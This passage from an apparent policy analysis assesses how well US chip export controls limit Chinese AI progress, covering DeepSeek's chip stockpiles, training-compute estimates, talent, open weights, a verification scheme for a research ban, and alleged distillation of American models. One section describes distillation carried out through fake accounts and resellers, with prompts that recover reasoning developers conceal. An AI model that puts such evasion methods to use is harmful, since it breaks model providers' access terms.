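The November 2026 rule comes close to an experiment because it threatens over a third of the compute available to Chinese companies. If a lack of compute is holding them back, their lag on CAISI's tests should grow from about six months to nine or more by the end of 2027, and Moonshot should release major models less often. If the lag stays at six months or less while China's share of compute falls, the controls affect Chinese models less than supporters of the controls think. American companies are also making their models harder to copy, which could cause the same delays. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing developers that relied on overseas data centers with those that mostly used chips in China.

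If Beijing lets companies buy large numbers of H200s and Chinese models then catch up within a year, a lack of chips was probably the main obstacle.

The number of AI chips Huawei can make with Chinese memory is a key measure of China's progress in chipmaking. Output well above 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028 would mean that China is replacing foreign suppliers faster than Epoch AI expects. If a Chinese EUV machine produced working chips by 2028, the government's target, that would be stronger evidence and would cut the estimated delay by about three years.

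The US Commerce Department could settle part of the dispute sooner by publishing how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk could only estimate at between 600,000 and 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Early in 2027 the department should have license applications from the data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the new limit. It should be able to work out the total from these applications and publish it without naming any customer.

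## AI capability that chip controls do not reach: stockpiles, talent and open weights

How quickly Chinese companies could build a dangerous AI model depends on the chips they use, what their researchers know, and which finished models they can download or imitate. Even an exact count of the chips would therefore not be enough to estimate that speed. Export controls on hardware affect researchers' knowledge and access to finished models only indirectly.

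### No agreed line to stop short of

Latent AI capability, by analogy with nuclear latency, would be the means to reach a dangerous level of AI quickly: enough working chips, people who know how to use them, and data and methods for training. The comparison holds in part, because a large data center, like an enrichment plant, can serve ordinary customers for years and then be switched to another use without new imports.

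Governments have not agreed on what level of AI capability is dangerous. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶, ten times higher. Both thresholds measure training computation, and as methods improve, developers need less of it to reach the same capabilities. Any estimate of a breakout time for AI first requires a definition of the capability that would count as breakout.

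A government that wants a bomb also has to decide to enrich uranium further than its reactors need. AI developers may never face such a decision, because a model that gets better at finding faults in its customers' software also gets better at attacking other software. A state with no AI industry can also gain a capability by waiting until someone publishes a model that has it, whereas no state has ever acquired an enrichment plant that way.

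### The chips DeepSeek already had

DeepSeek's holdings are the best-documented stockpile. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. According to Baptista, High-Flyer started a cluster of 1,100 Nvidia A100 chips in 2020 and completed another of about 10,000 a year later, at a total cost of 1.2 billion yuan. The United States did not restrict sales of the A100 to China until 2022.

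DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on H800s, the slowed-down chips that Nvidia could sell in China for about a year. In *DeepSeek*, his 2025 testimony to Congress, Allen says former officials told him that the government had realized by December 2022 that these sales were defeating its policy. The government did not stop them until October 2023, and in that time Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products in China. Allen thinks DeepSeek probably used many H800s, because its engineering suits chips with slow connections.

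SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, which relies partly on unnamed industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 60,000 Nvidia chips between them in early 2025. The table converts these chips to H100 equivalents using the processing score in the American export rules.

| Chip | Number | Equivalent in H100s | Legal to sell to China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Until 2022 |
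| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Until April 2025, later with a license |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Not at the time |

If the estimate is right, the companies could have bought nearly two-thirds of this processing power legally. But the stockpile does not seem to have been enough. A senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official did not explain how the government knew, and DeepSeek did not comment.

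Any control that buyers expect gives them a reason to stock up before it takes effect, and Chinese chipmakers did so too. Allen's industry sources told him that two companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought American chipmaking tools they did not need, on the principle of "buy everything you can, while you can". SMIC, which did need the tools, bought them from the two companies in a deal completed in early 2025. Huawei used shell companies to order large numbers of chips from TSMC before the United States tightened its rules for manufacturers.

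### Three clusters and one training run

The value of a stockpile depends on how long it would take to train a model on it. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter a model uses on each token, or piece of text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's paper on a later generation of models, reports that the larger model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The main training run therefore took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold.

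The number of days such a run takes is its total number of operations divided by the number the chips perform each day. That daily number is the product of the number of chips, the speed of each, the share of that speed a developer achieves in practice and the number of seconds in a day. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's full speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At a fifth of that speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10,000 × 1,979 trillion × 0.2 × 86,400 seconds = 3.4 × 10²³ operations a day and finish the run in about 28 days.

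| Cluster | Speed of each chip (trillion operations a second) | Share achieved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | 312 | 40 percent | 90 |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,979 | 20 percent | 28 |
| 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs | About 990 | 10 percent | 7 |

The shares are assumptions. The A100's speed is for 16-bit numbers, at which developers usually get closer to the maximum, and Huawei's share is low to allow for its less mature software. The times cover only one successful training run. Allen points out that the $5.6 million cost reported for DeepSeek's V3 excludes the hundreds of experiments before the final run and the later training that makes a raw model useful.

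Chips that High-Flyer bought in 2021 could in principle repeat the main training run of a 2026 model in about three months. They are much too slow to keep up with the leading developers, whose runs keep growing, so a stockpile quickly loses its value in that race. It loses value slowly, if at all, as a way to reach a fixed level of ability, because better methods can reduce the compute needed. If they halved it, the same chips could reach the 2026 model's level in about 45 days.

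The last row of the table describes a data center that DeepSeek reportedly plans to build in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) says the company intends to use the chips to answer users and has no current plans to train on them. To train on them later, it would need fast enough links between the chips and a lot of software work, but no new export license. Outsiders might not notice the change, since the building would draw power and give off heat either way. The supply of chips that could be switched to training is large, because most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than the most advanced models, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

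### Researchers and published methods

China also has many of the people it needs. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It found that 47 percent had earned their first degree in China and 28 percent worked there, up from 29 and 11 percent in 2019. The United States still employed the largest share, 42 percent. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers. More than half had only ever studied and worked in China, so tighter American visa rules would not have affected their training.

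*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that the world has only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers relevant to the most advanced AI. Many of their ideas need little equipment. The paper cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to come up with around half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A single server holds that many chips, and no customs service could find every such server.

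However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and some of the most important methods are useful only at scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that developers with less compute find it harder both to run experiments and to train large models. Chip controls therefore slow research somewhat, though they do not stop researchers from having ideas.

Developers publish much of what they learn. *DeepSeek-V4* explains, with equations, how DeepSeek cut the computation per token on very long texts to 27 percent of what its previous model required. Any competent team can try the same method and get more out of its chips. Allen writes that some of DeepSeek's earlier techniques were new, while American companies already knew others but had kept them secret. That secrecy evidently did not stop a capable team in China from finding them independently.

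Published papers and open releases leave out a good deal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the full recipe for its training data. Papers also seldom describe the failures that taught a team what to avoid. Montgomery made the same point about centrifuge drawings, but tacit knowledge is probably a weaker barrier in AI, because a team with a few chips can test an idea in days and try again.

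### Weights that nobody can take back

Using a downloaded model takes much less know-how than building one. DeepSeek stores most of V4's parameters in half a byte each, so the larger V4 model takes up a little over 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Once thousands of people have copies, the developer cannot recall them, fix faults in them or find out how people use them.

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on a public message board. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the copies kept spreading. In March, a Stanford team with access to LLaMA spent less than $600 training a small version to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Meta gave up on restricting access and released the next version for general use in July.

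Thieves can also take the knowledge behind a model. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A thief who got the weights of a leading model would gain more, because they would not need the compute used to train it.

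Open releases have a similar effect, but with the owner's consent. Raschka found that several major ones trailed the best closed models by roughly two to six months when they came out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind, and Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, was 175 days behind. Amazon can buy as many chips as it can afford, and by publishing Ergo it gave developers who cannot buy those chips a model trained on them. Ergo added little for Chinese developers, because Kimi was already about three months ahead of it. It is worth more to countries without strong models of their own.

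The lag is longer for some dangerous skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry rates the Chinese model GLM-5.3 as the best open model for cybersecurity tasks, and about as capable at them as closed models were six or seven months earlier.

A developer can try to keep dangerous skills out of a model. Moonshot said it had removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. Moonshot's restraint is welcome and shows that Chinese developers also worry about misuse, but most hacking ability seems to come from general programming skill. Someone with the weights could also train the model on the missing material, at far lower cost than building a new one.

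### Learning from another model's answers

Developers can learn from a closed model without getting its weights. In distillation, they train another model on a strong model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from Alibaba. They paid for each answer once and could use it as often as they liked.

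On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they wrote that Moonshot had drawn millions of exchanges from American models and that Z.AI had drawn billions of tokens. The companies allegedly used fake accounts and resellers to hide where the requests came from, and asked models to explain the reasoning behind answers already given, to recover steps that American developers conceal. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of all this, which is a weaker charge than saying it directed the companies.

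A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusation as an attack on the country's AI development. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, though they promised nothing specific. They are right that the technique is standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading, mostly American developers, accepts in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that distillation is a cheap and legitimate way to pass skills between models when the owner agrees. DeepSeek used it to combine several of its own specialist models into V4. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how American companies build on Chinese work as well, but they mostly use models that Chinese developers have chosen to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, restrict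 the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

People who know the industry disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. The quantities support the second view. Ten billion tokens would be only 0.03 percent of the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V4, so distillation cannot replace the main training run or the chips it needs. But a small number of excellent examples can matter a great deal in the last stage of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, and could save a developer months of trial and error. A model's answers do not reveal how its designers made it efficient, so DeepSeek must have worked out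 its savings in computation itself or read about them elsewhere.

Distillation also keeps the student model dependent on the teacher model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. If American companies block it effectively, Chinese models should fall further behind, and Z.AI's delayed flagship may be an early sign.

### Running a model still takes chips

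Supporters of chip controls reply that a model is of limited use without enough chips to run it at scale. One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek's V4 and serve a small group of users. The company's planned data center in Inner Mongolia would have 20,000 times as many chips, all used to serve users. A government that wants AI in every ministry and factory, or thousands of copies working on weapons research, needs a similar number of chips. Saif Khan, a former White House official, told Reuters that China has a "massive shortfall" of domestically produced AI chips.

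Chip controls are therefore better at limiting how much work a country can do with AI than at limiting what its best model can do. This helps against a rival army or economy, but does little against a criminal group that wants to break into one hospital, because a single rented server may be enough for that.

### Restricting weights and algorithms

Because chip controls miss much of what makes AI capable, some governments and researchers have considered restricting the other ingredients. Weights are the easiest of these to define. The Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, would have required a license to export the closed weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Mozilla writes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

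An American ban on open weights would have kept Amazon from publishing Ergo, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, a better model, remained free to download from China. It would also have taken American open models away from universities and small companies. A ban could work only if China joined it, but Chinese developers have used open releases to win customers abroad. A government could instead require developers to test models for dangerous skills before publishing them, and to delay any that have such skills. This would do less harm than a ban and could still give software owners time to make repairs, but it would also need Chinese cooperation to cover the best open models. Better security against theft is the only measure a country can usefully take alone, although it does nothing about models that their owners publish.

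Restricting algorithms would be harder. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence and asks how governments could check that nobody continued the research. He lists 28 possible methods, including rewards for whistleblowers, inspectors inside AI companies, and software that reviews a company's code for forbidden work. He speculates that a ban would cut research on the most advanced AI to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, mostly because companies and investors obey the law. The remaining research would be hard to find, since half of the useful ideas may need only one server.

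Without such an agreement, a government that restricted its own researchers would mainly slow its own companies. Secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union or Britain from building atomic bombs after 1945, and AI methods are easier to rediscover because many more people work on them.

Chips could become more important again if AI systems take over most of the research, as Scher expects. A country could then add researchers by running more copies of a model, so a chip shortage would also limit how many researchers it had.
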